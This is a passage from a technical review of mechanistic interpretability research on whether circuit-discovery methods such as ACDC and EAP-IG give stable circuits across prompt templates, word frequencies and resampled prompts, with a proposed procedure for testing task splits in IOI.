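Li and Subramani compared prompts within a task without separating them by template, so they could not tell how much of the variation between neurons comes from wording. But their results do show that neither level is neutral for clustering, since grouping prompts by whole components could hide a real difference between templates, while grouping them by neurons could make almost any two prompts look different. Li and Subramani also tried sparse features (directions learned by an additional network) on Gemma-2-2B, and these recurred only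 slightly more often than neurons.

### Heads that represent the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chose attention heads by what their outputs mean. It compared prompts that describe a task, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with prompts that give examples, such as "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". Models can do much better with one wording than another. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on antonyms varied by a factor of four.

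Some attention heads produce outputs that resemble words for the task. When Yang and colleagues converted the output of one such head into vocabulary scores, the top words were forms of "cities" on prompts about capitals and forms of "companies" on prompts about who makes a product. They call such heads lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its ten top-scoring words is on a list of terms that describe the task. It qualifies for a prompting style if it qualifies on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

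They identified these heads separately for each style, using only prompts that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly. Across 17 tasks, the two styles shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. The figure covers only one kind of head, and the 10% requirement is lenient, so a head can count as shared even if it is inactive on most prompts. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the two styles rely on mostly different heads for function vectors, another kind of task representation.

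The causal test is stronger evidence than a list of shared heads because it tests what the heads' outputs do. Yang and colleagues recorded the average output of the lexical task heads on one kind of prompt and inserted it, at various strengths, into bare prompts such as "Japan:", which do not specify a task. This raised accuracy by similar amounts whether the outputs came from prompts that described the task or gave examples of it. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect, even though related tasks use some of the same heads. The shared heads therefore carry similar information in both prompt styles. The effect ranged from about 10% to 90% of task performance, depending on the task.

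Differences between prompts could then come from how strongly the same heads respond. Prompts the model answered correctly activated more of the lexical task heads, and did so more strongly, than prompts it got wrong. When Yang and colleagues inserted the heads' stronger outputs from successful prompts into failed ones, the model corrected some of its answers.

Any method that reduces each prompt to a list of parts can make a difference in strength look like a difference in which parts are used. Suppose a head contributes 0.6 on one prompt and 0.4 on another, and the cutoff is 0.5. The head belongs to the first circuit but not the second, although it serves the same purpose in both prompts. If several heads vary together in this way, the prompts could form two clean clusters that differ only in how strongly those heads contribute.

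## Control experiments that separate different mechanisms from search noise

The circuits found for two prompt templates can differ because the model handles the templates differently, or because the search gives varying results even within one template. One way to tell these apart is to repeat the search on prompts from the same template and see how much the circuit changes. If those circuits differ as much as circuits from different templates do, the difference between templates is not evidence of different mechanisms.

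Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment of this kind in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed between common and rare words, but most of these differences had little effect on what the circuits could do. The researchers call this mismatch "phantom specialization".

### Copying rare and common words

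The main task is pure copying. The model reads five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words as a distraction, and then the first five again. It should predict the sixth word, because it followed the first five earlier. The words are random, so a researcher can replace common words with rare ones without changing the rule or the layout of the prompt.

The researchers used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Because the models' training text is public, the researchers could count how often each word appears in it. They sorted words into four frequency bands (low, medium, high and very high), each with 703 lowercase words and the same mix of word lengths. For a fifth condition, the control, they drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

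ACDC was run on three independent sets of prompts for each condition, producing 75 circuits in total. Each model had one ACDC threshold, chosen on the control prompts and used for every band, so differences between bands could not come from separate tuning.

The models with more than 70 million parameters predicted the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band, and each circuit kept at least 80% of its model's accuracy. Pythia-70M was right only 30–67% of the time, which makes its results harder to interpret.

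In the table, "rare" combines the low and medium bands and "common" combines the other two. The last two columns give accuracy.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Rare-word circuits on common words | Common-word circuits on rare words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 43.1% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 91.8% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96.5% | 91.7% |
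| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 92.5% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 92.1% | 71.7% |

Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by at most 0.032. The confidence interval for this gap excluded zero in every model, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC selects. A researcher who ran one search per band in Pythia-1.4B would have found an overlap of about 0.37 between bands and might have inferred different mechanisms, even though two searches on the same band overlapped by only 0.39.

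The accuracy columns look more like specialisation, because rare-word circuits worked better on common words than common-word circuits did on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size. In the four larger models, ACDC kept more edges for rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, it kept 3.2% of the graph's edges for the low-frequency band and 2.5% for the very high band. The two columns also use different test prompts, so some of the difference may arise because rare words are harder.

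### Edges that the circuits do not share

The researchers next asked which edges the circuits needed. When they kept only the edges common to all five conditions, they preserved 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-70M but 14% in Pythia-1.4B. When they kept every edge that appeared in at least three conditions, they recovered at least 99% of the missing accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

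OR combinations could explain why the strict intersection does so badly, since their edges are interchangeable and each search may keep a different one. A majority rule is more likely to keep at least one.

Repeated searches on a single band support this explanation. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of the edges appeared in all three circuits from the same band. Yet a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another draw of its band averaged 99–102% of its accuracy on its own draw, depending on the model. In the models above 70 million parameters, 52–79% of edges were missing from at least one other circuit for the same band that worked about as well, so none of those edges is indispensable for that band.

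By contrast, removing a whole circuit from the model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases. A circuit can therefore be necessary as a whole even if more than half of its edges are individually replaceable.

To test whether the unshared edges were specialised, the researchers added one band's unshared edges to the core common to all conditions and measured the gain in accuracy on every band. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the edges' own band and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the gain on other bands was 81–97% of the gain on the edges' own band. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1–3 points.

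Bayat Makou and colleagues define these added edges as the ones selected in only one condition. But they may have added every circuit edge outside the core, because the gain equals the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in every model. If so, the test shows that the unshared parts of the circuits are broadly useful, but it doesn't isolate the edges found for only one band.

The edges still had a small advantage of 1.6–2.9 points on their own band. The researchers argue that resample ablation caused it, since it disappeared under zero ablation. But zero ablation damaged the three largest models so badly that the added edges raised accuracy by at most 0.4 points, so almost no advantage could have appeared. Under mean ablation, the advantage was not statistically significant in any model, but in the three largest it was 4.8–6.9 points, more than under resample ablation. A small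 amount of real specialisation is therefore still possible.

Averages can also hide a failure in one direction. In another test on Pythia-160M, the researchers removed the ten distracting words and found new circuits:

| Circuit found on | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts without distractors | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Prompts with distractors | 88.9% | 92.4% |

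They report a transfer efficiency of 96.7%, which matches the average accuracy on the other variant divided by the average accuracy on the circuit's own variant. The figure is high partly because the circuit found with distractors outperformed the other circuit even on prompts without them. The circuit found without distractors fell 12 points short on prompts that had them. Rai and colleagues would probably have classed this pair as a one-way transfer, depending on the noise floor.

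As a check on ACDC, the comparison of bands was repeated with EAP-IG. The EAP-IG circuits overlapped with ACDC's by only 0.28–0.60, but they also had no consistent advantage on their own band. The largest difference at any circuit size was 4.6 points.

### Swapping internal states between bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the full models, without using any circuit. They inserted a model's internal state at the last token of one prompt into a run on a second prompt, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did in their entity-binding experiments. If the rest of the model can use that state, the model should give the first prompt's answer.

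At the layer where this worked best, the models with more than 70 million parameters gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. Whether the two prompts came from the same band or different ones changed this rate by at most 0.4 points.

This shows that later layers can read the answer from either band, but it is weaker evidence that the model found the answer the same way in both. The best layer was always in the later part of the network, and in Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M it was the last or nearly the last. By then the state may already contain the answer, so inserting that state would work regardless of how the model had computed the answer.

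Word frequency did affect when the models' predictions settled. The researchers converted the internal states at each layer into vocabulary scores and found that predictions settled 78–90% of the way through the layers for rare words, compared with 61–72% for common words. They do not know what causes the delay. The circuits reproduced it, so comparing and transferring circuits can miss differences in how a model processes two kinds of prompt.

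### Keeping edges that the search did not select

The accuracy of a circuit also depends on what researchers count as part of it. An edge-level test keeps only the edges the search selected. A source-level test, which is more common, keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. If a head has 200 outgoing edges and the search selects three of them, the edge-level test ablates the other 197, while the source-level test leaves them intact.

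The extra edges can provide routes that the circuit lacks. In Pythia-1.4B, the core common to all conditions was about 12% accurate in the edge-level test and about 97% accurate in the source-level test, a difference of 85 points. In Pythia-70M, the difference was 22 points.

Source-level testing also makes circuits look more alike. Two circuits that select different edges from the same heads become identical once the test restores all of those heads' outputs. A researcher could then mistake two incomplete circuits for two complete ones that work equally well.

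The 85-point difference applies to the core, though, which is incomplete because it leaves out everything the conditions do not share. The full circuits in Pythia-1.4B averaged 88% in the edge-level test, so their average accuracy could rise by at most 12 points.

### Small models with two known mechanisms

A test that never finds different mechanisms may be too insensitive to detect them. Bayat Makou and colleagues checked for this with a positive control, a case in which they already knew a model used two mechanisms.

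The experiment used ten small transformers, each with four layers and four heads per layer, trained on a task with two rules. The first token of each prompt was a cue that determined which rule applied. Under one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of the last token and copy whatever followed it. Under the other, it had to ignore the earlier text and give the answer it had memorised for the last token during training. Two prompts that differed only in the cue could have different answers.

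Seven of the ten models learned both rules. The researchers then ablated whole groups of components to see whether each model used different parts for each rule. In six models, removing the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not recall, while removing the MLP blocks in those layers impaired recall but not copying. They ran the circuit search and transfer tests on these six:

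| | Same rule, different draws | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit overlap | 0.789 | 0.211 |
| Accuracy relative to the circuit's own test prompts | 0.999 | – |
| Accuracy on the other rule's prompts | – | 0.577 |
| Transfer efficiency of rule-specific edges | – | −0.056 |

The accuracy of 0.577 is close to chance, since the test compares only two answers, the right one and the one the other rule would give. The transfer efficiency was negative because edges specific to one rule slightly reduced accuracy on the other. In the frequency experiments, the corresponding efficiency was 0.81–0.99. The circuits also overlapped only slightly more than their sizes alone would predict (0.141).

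The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms that use largely separate components. This was an easy case, because one rule depended on attention and the other on MLP blocks, and the researchers had excluded models without a clear separation. Mechanisms in ordinary language models may share most of their components. In IOI, for example, the model uses name-mover head 9.9 for both name orders but feeds it different signals. The positive control does not show whether the tests would detect such a difference.

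### The same comparison on verb agreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the frequency experiment on subject-verb agreement. Each prompt contained a subject followed by a noun of the opposite grammatical number, and the model had to choose between "is" and "are". They extracted another 75 circuits but based the main comparison on the three bands in which they could match word lengths.

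In four of the five models, circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-410M, they overlapped less (0.63 versus 0.69). Transfer efficiency ranged from 0.94 to 0.99, and the circuits' advantage on their own band ranged from 0.2 to 1.9 points. Only the largest advantage, in Pythia-410M, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy, as on the copying task.

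The one-way pattern did not carry over to the agreement task. Rare-word circuits were not consistently larger there, and in four models the common-word circuits transferred better. This fits the explanation that circuit size caused the pattern on the copying task. The researchers did not repeat the swaps of internal states or the EAP-IG comparison for agreement, so the evidence from that task is narrower.

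### What the frequency experiments could miss

The copying experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a circuit's advantage on its own band only if that advantage was at least 1.3–2.6 points, depending on the model. It can therefore rule out a large average difference between bands, but it is less useful for deciding whether a difference of one or two points is real.

A more serious limitation is that ACDC, as used here, keeps or removes an edge at every token position at once. If a model uses the same edge at the third word on one template and at the fifth word on another, each template's circuit includes the edge at both positions, and the circuits transfer perfectly despite the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that an edge's importance at each position varied more between bands than between repeated draws, but the effect was tiny.

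Their prompts all had the same layout, which gave little reason to expect a large effect of position. But the answer's position differs between ABBA and BABA prompts. EAP-IG in its usual form also pools positions, so a circuit that transfers between the two name orders could still use its edges differently in each.

Comparing edges also does not show what information passes along them. Two kinds of prompt could involve different features passing along the same edges, and the circuits would look identical. The experiment did not examine features inside components.

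### Redrawing the prompts

Repeated searches also disagree when researchers use gradient-based scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as an average that must be estimated from a limited sample of prompts. They measured how much an edge's effect varied between prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation was often about half the mean when they ablated each edge directly, but often larger than the mean when they used EAP scores.

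The average over many prompts is much more precise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error with 100 prompts is 10% of the mean. That is precise enough to separate a very important edge from a useless one, but edges near the cutoff may have almost equal averages, so a small error can determine which of them enter the circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that even the sign of an edge's score can change between samples of prompts. Across ten samples, 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 had both positive and negative scores on IOI, as did 6.5% of edges in a Qwen-2.5 model on multiple-choice questions.

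Méloux and colleagues repeated the EAP-IG search after changing the data in three ways. They resampled the original prompts with replacement, generated new prompts from the same source, or reworded the prompts. They did not reword the agreement prompts, which leaves five combinations of task and model with results for all three changes:

| Average overlap between circuits | Resampled | New prompts | Reworded |
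|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Average of the five | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Rewording the prompts changed the circuits about as much as generating new prompts did. The low overlap after resampling is odd, because resampled sets share many of their prompts, while newly generated sets need not share any. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the circuits from the resampling test were also worse, disagreeing with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from newly generated prompts. Resampling alone is unlikely to cause such a large difference, so the tests may also have differed in their starting data. The first column is therefore a poor guide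 to how much noise to expect in general.

The circuits were also very small, with between 7 and 26 edges in the two Llama models at the standard settings. Two seven-edge circuits that share six edges have an overlap of only 6/8, or 0.75. On agreement in GPT-2 small, every search returned the same single edge, so the overlap was 1.

The choice of method can affect the circuit even more than the choice of data. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues found a 10-edge and a 28-edge greater-than circuit by changing how they combined the scores and what they substituted for ablated signals. The circuits shared only three edges, but they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts.

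Méloux and colleagues distinguish two reasons why circuits vary. One is sampling error, which shrinks as researchers add prompts. The other is that several circuits may explain the behaviour equally well, which more data would not change. Their experiments measure the total variation but cannot show how much comes from each.

### Reducing the noise with a different score

Better scoring can remove some of the variation. Wu and colleagues designed CEAP, their variant of EAP-IG, partly to do this. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives the larger score to the branch that contributes more.

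The stability test for CEAP used four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, drawn from a pool of about 10,000, and a circuit was found on each sample. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as EAP-IG circuits overall. The CEAP circuits were not consistently more faithful, so the gain was mostly in reproducibility.

Noise alone is a poor explanation for the two groups of agreement templates that Wu and colleagues found with this score. If each prompt's circuit were mostly a random choice among equivalent edges, circuits within a group would overlap as little as circuits from different groups. The position of the changed noun could still explain the groups, because averaging does not remove that kind of systematic difference.

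### Rewording instructions for a model that grades text

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in larger models on the more practical task of grading text, for example by rating a sentence's grammar from 1 to 5. They traced circuits in five models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using a version of edge attribution patching that keeps token positions separate.

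To measure search noise, researchers split a task's data in half and compared the circuits from each half. They then reworded the instructions and traced the circuits again in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The new circuits overlapped with the originals about as much as the two halves' circuits overlapped with each other. Only renaming the prompt's field labels noticeably lowered the overlap.

A comparison with split halves is informative only if the halves agree reasonably well. In the larger models of this study, the same components tended to recur, but the highest-scoring edges varied between halves. A baseline that noisy could hide a moderate effect of wording.

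Changing the form of the answer had a clearer effect. Feldhus and colleagues asked Gemma-3-12B to judge grammar with either a rating or a yes-or-no verdict. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed, nine were only in the rating circuit, five were only in the yes-or-no circuit, and three were in both. They propose that the shared part makes the judgement and the rest converts it into the requested form.

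Feldhus and colleagues tested this by recording the shared components' activity on prompts that received a high rating and inserting it into yes-or-no prompts that would normally get a negative verdict. In Qwen2.5-7B, the verdict became positive at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks. In Gemma-3-27B, it became positive 97% of the time on one task and at most about 5% of the time on the other four. They mostly attribute the failures to the stage that produces the answer, but accept that the shared components might carry a signal specific to one format.

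### Word frequency and sentence structure

None of these controls directly contradicts the results on templates. They show that circuits can differ even when the mechanism is the same, which is a reason to distrust overlap as evidence. Some differences between circuits may still reflect different mechanisms.

Changing word frequency is also a much milder intervention than changing name order. In the copying task, the answer stays at the same position and the same rule finds it, whatever the words are. In IOI, swapping the names moves the answer, and the circuit in GPT-2 small relies mostly on position. This is a specific reason to expect the model to process ABBA and BABA prompts differently, and it doesn't apply to rare and common words.

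The controls weaken some of the evidence from templates. The single-prompt circuits of Franco and colleagues fell into clusters that matched the name orders. Search noise cannot explain this, because noise would not group prompts by a label that the algorithm was not given. But word frequency also systematically changed which edges the search selected, with little effect on performance. A clean cluster is therefore good evidence that something about the prompts affects the circuit, but it does not show that the model uses different methods to solve different prompts.

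Rai and colleagues found that circuits failed to transfer between names and letters. These failures are stronger evidence because they concern what the circuits can do and recurred in three models, although the noise floor does not include variation between searches.

Chen and colleagues' exclusion experiment does not depend on overlap, but because of search noise it could still have missed a pooled circuit that lacks the core.

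The edges a circuit needs can also change with the prompts even when the mechanism stays the same. In the larger Pythia models, ACDC kept more edges for rare words than for common ones, and the common-word circuits lost accuracy on rare words even though the copying rule was identical. A circuit for both kinds of word has to handle the rare words, which are harder, so edges that a search on common words alone would leave out may look necessary on the pooled prompts.

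## How to split a task and test the split

None of the experiments so far included every check needed to support a claim about splitting. Chen and colleagues forbade a set of edges but did not report how well their ABBA circuits performed on BABA prompts. Rai and colleagues measured transfer but based each score on a single search. The procedure below combines their checks with several others. Steps credited to a study come from its design, and the rest are proposals.

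### Choosing the parts

Each part should keep the contrast that defines the task. In IOI, a model has to find the receiver whether that name comes first or second. Splitting by wording keeps this contrast because every wording comes in both name orders. If researchers split by name order instead, the receiver is always in the same position within each part, so a circuit can succeed by using position alone. They then have to restore the contrast when they score the circuits. They can do this by pairing every ABBA prompt with a BABA prompt that has the same names, place and object, and testing each circuit on both.

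The corrupted prompts should also differ from the clean ones in the same way in every part, since patching finds the edges that carry the difference. For two-person IOI, Rai and colleagues always replaced the giver's second mention with a random third name, which kept the prompt the same length. Wu and colleagues' agreement templates were not uniform in this way, because the changed noun was last in some templates and earlier in others.

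Name order, wording and length should vary independently. If most ABBA prompts were also long, nobody could tell whether name order or length had changed the circuit. Franco and colleagues crossed two name orders with fifteen wordings, which let them see that circuits varied with name order in GPT-2 small and with wording in Pythia-160M. Adding a short and a long version of each prompt would give 2 × 15 × 2 = 60 combinations. Each combination should use the same mix of objects, because the IOI circuit does worse with some objects than with others.

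A researcher can choose how to divide a task in advance or use a clustering algorithm to find the groups. A division chosen in advance tests a stated hypothesis but can miss one that nobody expected. Clustering can find an unexpected division, but it also returns groups when no real division exists. To guard against this, Rai and colleagues used 60% of their prompts to form groups and find circuits, 20% to tune the method and 20% for testing. They also compared the clusters with random groups.

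A harder test uses new prompts. The researcher first states what the prompts in a cluster have in common, such as "the receiver's name comes first". They then write some new prompts that fit this description and some that don't, search for a circuit again on each kind, and check whether the circuits differ as before. If nobody can state a rule that works on new prompts, the cluster may still describe the original sample, but it can't be used to predict how the model will handle other prompts.

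### Token positions are pooled too

Splitting a task by template doesn't remove pooling across token positions. Most automated searches give each edge one score for the whole prompt, so an edge that matters at a single token enters the circuit at every token. Haklay and colleagues developed position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), which scores each edge separately at each position.

Ordinary EAP, like EAP-IG, multiplies the change in an edge's signal by a gradient. This works if the edge joins two components at the same token, but attention also carries information between tokens. PEAP therefore adds edges inside each attention head. A head at token t reads from an earlier token s through its query at t, its key at s and its value at s. To score one of these edges, PEAP corrupts only the corresponding query, key or value vector, recalculates the head's output at t, and multiplies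 the change in output by the gradient there.

Haklay and colleagues tried this on the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, using 500 prompts to find circuits and 500 to test them. The position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits and were about as faithful. Much of the reduction is presumably because a position-blind circuit has to include an edge at every token or at none.

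All the greater-than prompts had the same number of tokens. For prompts whose tokens don't line up, Haklay and colleagues use a schema that divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" and "Black Plague" can both be the "subject" span, although one is longer. The method adds up an edge's scores within each span and then averages these sums over prompts. A language model can write and apply the schema, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human-written schemas.

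For IOI, Wang and colleagues labelled five tokens by hand: the receiver's name, the giver's first mention, the token after it, the giver's second mention and the last token. Zhang and colleagues added the first token of the prompt and positions at fixed distances from the end, for 25 position rules in total. With 144 heads, this left 3,574 pairs of head and position that they could add to the published circuit.

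The choice of labels can determine whether the ABBA and BABA circuits look alike. Suppose a head always reads the first name. The circuits differ under the labels "receiver" and "giver", because the head reads the receiver in ABBA and the giver in BABA, but they match under "first name" and "second name". For a head that always reads the receiver, the circuits match under the role labels and differ under the position labels. Comparing the circuits under both sets of labels would help distinguish a position shortcut from a mechanism that finds the receiver. The schemas of Haklay and colleagues assume that spans come in the same order in every prompt, so with role labels each name order needs its own circuit search.

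Splitting is still necessary with position-aware scores. PEAP takes a signed average over prompts, so an edge's opposite effects on ABBA and BABA can cancel.

### Making the searches comparable

Each circuit should first pass on its own part of the task, but searches often find circuits that don't. Rai and colleagues found that 17 of 59 EAP circuits scored below 0.3 on new prompts of the variant they came from, and one IOI circuit in GPT-2 small scored −0.85. They warn against drawing conclusions about mechanisms from differences between such circuits.

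All parts should also use the same ablation baseline. Suppose a researcher uses mean ablation and averages over ABBA prompts for one part and BABA prompts for the other. The repeated name in ABBA prompts is always the second one, so components ablated with that average still supply the position of the answer. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, which avoids this leak, and the same set of prompts can be used for both name orders.

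Circuit size is harder to equalise. Rai and colleagues gave every circuit 5% of the edges, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used the same threshold for every ACDC search in a model. With a fixed size, a harder part of the task may get a worse circuit, and with a fixed threshold it may get a larger one. Either difference could look like a difference in mechanism. Comparing scores over a range of sizes is safer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reran its analysis with the next higher and lower thresholds, which changed circuit size by a factor of two to three but changed transfer efficiency by at most 5.5 points.

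A circuit's score on a single prompt can rise and fall erratically as the circuit grows. For such cases, Wu and colleagues give each size the worst score found at that size or any larger one. This prevents a researcher from choosing a size at which the circuit happens to score well.

Every search also needs repeating on newly drawn prompts with new names, places and objects. Chen and colleagues changed only the names in IOI prompts and found that EAP returned different circuits, which overlapped less as they grew larger.

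*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* used three draws per condition and estimated that reliably detecting its small differences in overlap would take two to five, depending on the model. On the agreement task, the researchers measured how much better circuits did on their own frequency band, then swapped the band labels within each draw in every possible way and counted how often the advantage was as large. Three bands and three draws allow 6³ = 216 labellings, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/216. Two parts, such as two name orders, allow only 2ⁿ labellings with n draws. Three draws therefore cannot give a p-value below 1/8, which is too high for a strict test, but five can give 1/32, or about 0.03.

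Models need separate analyses for the same reason that templates do. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuit size and the share of edges common to all conditions had a correlation of 0.96 when five models were pooled, but the correlation within a single model averaged 0.01.

### Scoring overlap, transfer and unions

An overlap figure means little without a ceiling and a floor. The ceiling is the overlap between circuits from separate draws of one part. The floor is the overlap expected by chance. If two circuits each contain a random share p of the edges, they have a share p² in common and cover 2p − p² between them, so

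chance overlap = p / (2 − p)

For circuits with 5% of the edges, this is 0.026. Rai and colleagues report a ceiling of 0.58. Their circuits for names and letters in GPT-2 small overlapped by 0.30, about halfway between 0.026 and 0.58.

Chance overlap is often too low a baseline for comparing circuits, because some components are useful for almost any task. Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole components for different tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 in the Gemma-2 models under EAP-IG. The circuits for IOI and Boolean logic were identical. A circuit found by the same method for an unrelated task is therefore a better baseline than a random set of edges.

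If two circuits differ in size, the ordinary overlap can also hide that one contains the other. For example, a 400-edge circuit entirely inside a 1,000-edge circuit has an overlap of only 0.4 with it. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studied string-editing operations, also divided the shared part by the size of the smaller circuit, which would give 1.0 here. Its circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting were among the most similar by both measures, yet they did worse on other tasks than the remaining circuits did.

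Transfer is better evidence, provided that the researcher scores every circuit on every part. The result is a table that can be read in two ways. These are the scores of Rai and colleagues' EAP-IG circuits in the two larger models:

| Model and source of circuit | Tested on ABBA | Tested on BABA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, ABBA | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Llama, BABA | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Qwen, ABBA | 0.96 | 0.86 |
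| Qwen, BABA | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On BABA prompts in Llama, the ABBA circuit scores 14 points lower than the BABA circuit, well outside the noise floor, so the transfer fails by Rai and colleagues' criterion. But the ABBA circuit scores 0.85 on both orders, and the gap exists because the BABA search found a circuit that scores higher on both. Evidence for different mechanisms should appear both down the columns, which compare circuits on the same prompts, and along the rows, which show whether one circuit's score depends on the kind of prompt.

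The next step is to run the union of the parts' circuits on each part, much as *Circuit Compositions* combined circuits for different tasks. Because the union has more edges than either circuit, it needs a control, such as one part's circuit plus enough random edges to match the union's size.

For every circuit, the researcher should report the score on each part and the lowest of these scores. The lowest score is unreliable when the parts are very small. Rai and colleagues measured resampling noise of about 5.6 points with 200 prompts, which implies roughly 18 points with 20. The worst of 60 combinations with 20 prompts each would therefore look bad even if the circuit did equally well on all of them. Splitting the same 1,200 prompts only by name order gives groups of 600 with about 3 points of noise, and splitting them only by wording gives groups of 80 with about 9. The researcher should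 also score the part that looks worst again on new prompts.

### The runs for IOI

Suppose that a set of edges, the core, looks indispensable for IOI but avoidable on each name order, as Chen and colleagues found. The following runs would test the possible explanations:

1. Search for circuits of k edges on ABBA prompts, on BABA prompts and on an even mix, with the same number of prompts each time. In GPT-2 small, k could be 1,000, or about 3% of the edges.
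2. Repeat the three searches with 2k edges.
3. Repeat all six with the core forbidden.
4. Run everything on five separate draws, which makes 60 searches.
5. Score every circuit on new ABBA and BABA prompts separately, keeping only the circuit's selected edges.
6. Combine the ABBA and BABA circuits from each draw and score the union on both orders.

Two controls would help interpret a failed search. The first is to forbid random sets of edges as large as the core, which gives a baseline for how often the pooled search fails. The second is to forbid the core while searching on an unrelated task. If that search also fails, the core contains something the model needs in general, such as the edge from the input to the first MLP block, and its importance for IOI is less interesting.

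The table shows what each explanation predicts for circuits without the core. The percentages are illustrative and give the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the right name above the wrong one, so 50% is chance.

| Explanation | One order's circuit tested on the other, k edges | Same test, 2k edges | Union, average of both orders | Pooled search without the core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
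| Shared mechanism | 95% | 96% | 96% | Succeeds with k edges |
| Two mechanisms | 50% | 52% | 95% | Fails with k, succeeds with 2k |
| Position shortcut | 3% | 4% | 50% | Fails with k and 2k |
| Size limit on one mechanism | 70% | 94% | 96% | Fails with k, succeeds with 2k |
| Search noise | 60–95%, and as variable on new draws of the same order | Varies | Varies | Succeeds in some draws |

If both orders share one mechanism, the ABBA circuit also works on BABA. It is then a pooled circuit without the core, and a pooled search that finds no such circuit has failed to find one that exists. If the orders share a mechanism but each needs a few extra edges, a small ABBA circuit transfers badly to BABA but a larger one transfers well. If the mechanisms are separate, doubling the size of the ABBA circuit helps little on BABA, because the added edges are still the ones that matter most on ABBA.

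The union of two opposite position shortcuts may score about 50% on both orders, or the stronger shortcut may determine the output and score near 100% on one order and near zero on the other. The average is about 50% either way, which is another reason to look at the separate scores.

Real results will be less clear-cut. For example, two genuine mechanisms could interfere with each other, so their union would fail even though neither is a shortcut. Chen and colleagues' searches succeeded on each order but failed on the pool. That pattern fits all three middle rows, and only the transfer and union scores would distinguish between them.

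A transfer table can show that a pooled search missed a better circuit, as it does for the ordinary circuits of Rai and colleagues. With direct ablation of edges in GPT-2 small, their BABA circuit scored above 0.9 on both orders, while the pooled circuit scored only 0.57 on ABBA. If a circuit must reach 0.8 on each order to pass the pooled task, only the BABA circuit passes, although both have the same number of edges. Any edge that the BABA circuit lacks is therefore dispensable for the pooled task at that size, even if the pooled search selected it.

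Sixty searches can take a lot of compute. The full ACDC pipeline in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* took about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. It makes sense to score an existing circuit on each part of the task first, and to run all sixty searches only if the scores differ enough to be worth explaining.

### Task, template, prompt or circuit

Researchers disagree about which set of prompts a circuit should explain. The usual choice is the task as people define it. Wu and colleagues give the best argument for this choice, even though they doubt that current models have one circuit per task. People can answer every IOI prompt with one procedure, so a single circuit should be able to do the same. A model that needs a separate procedure for each template stores redundant rules, and if intelligence is a form of compression, it understands the task less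 well. The human definition also supplies a standard that the model can fail, without which "repeat the first name" would be a good solution to ABBA prompts.

However, a task defined by people can be too narrow as well as too broad. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduced the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium and concluded that part of it is a more general procedure for copying an item from a list of options. The circuit for a task about the colours of objects shared about 78% of its attention heads with the IOI circuit. Researchers have to look at other tasks to find this, because splitting IOI further would never reveal it.

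The reasons to split a task by template are mostly practical. A template's prompts line up token by token, so averages and position-specific scores have a clear meaning. Wu and colleagues searched each template separately when they tested the stability of CEAP. But a task can have any number of templates, and many of them may make no difference to the model's computation. GPT-2 small's single-prompt IOI circuits showed no clear grouping by wording, so fifteen separate circuits would mostly duplicate one another.

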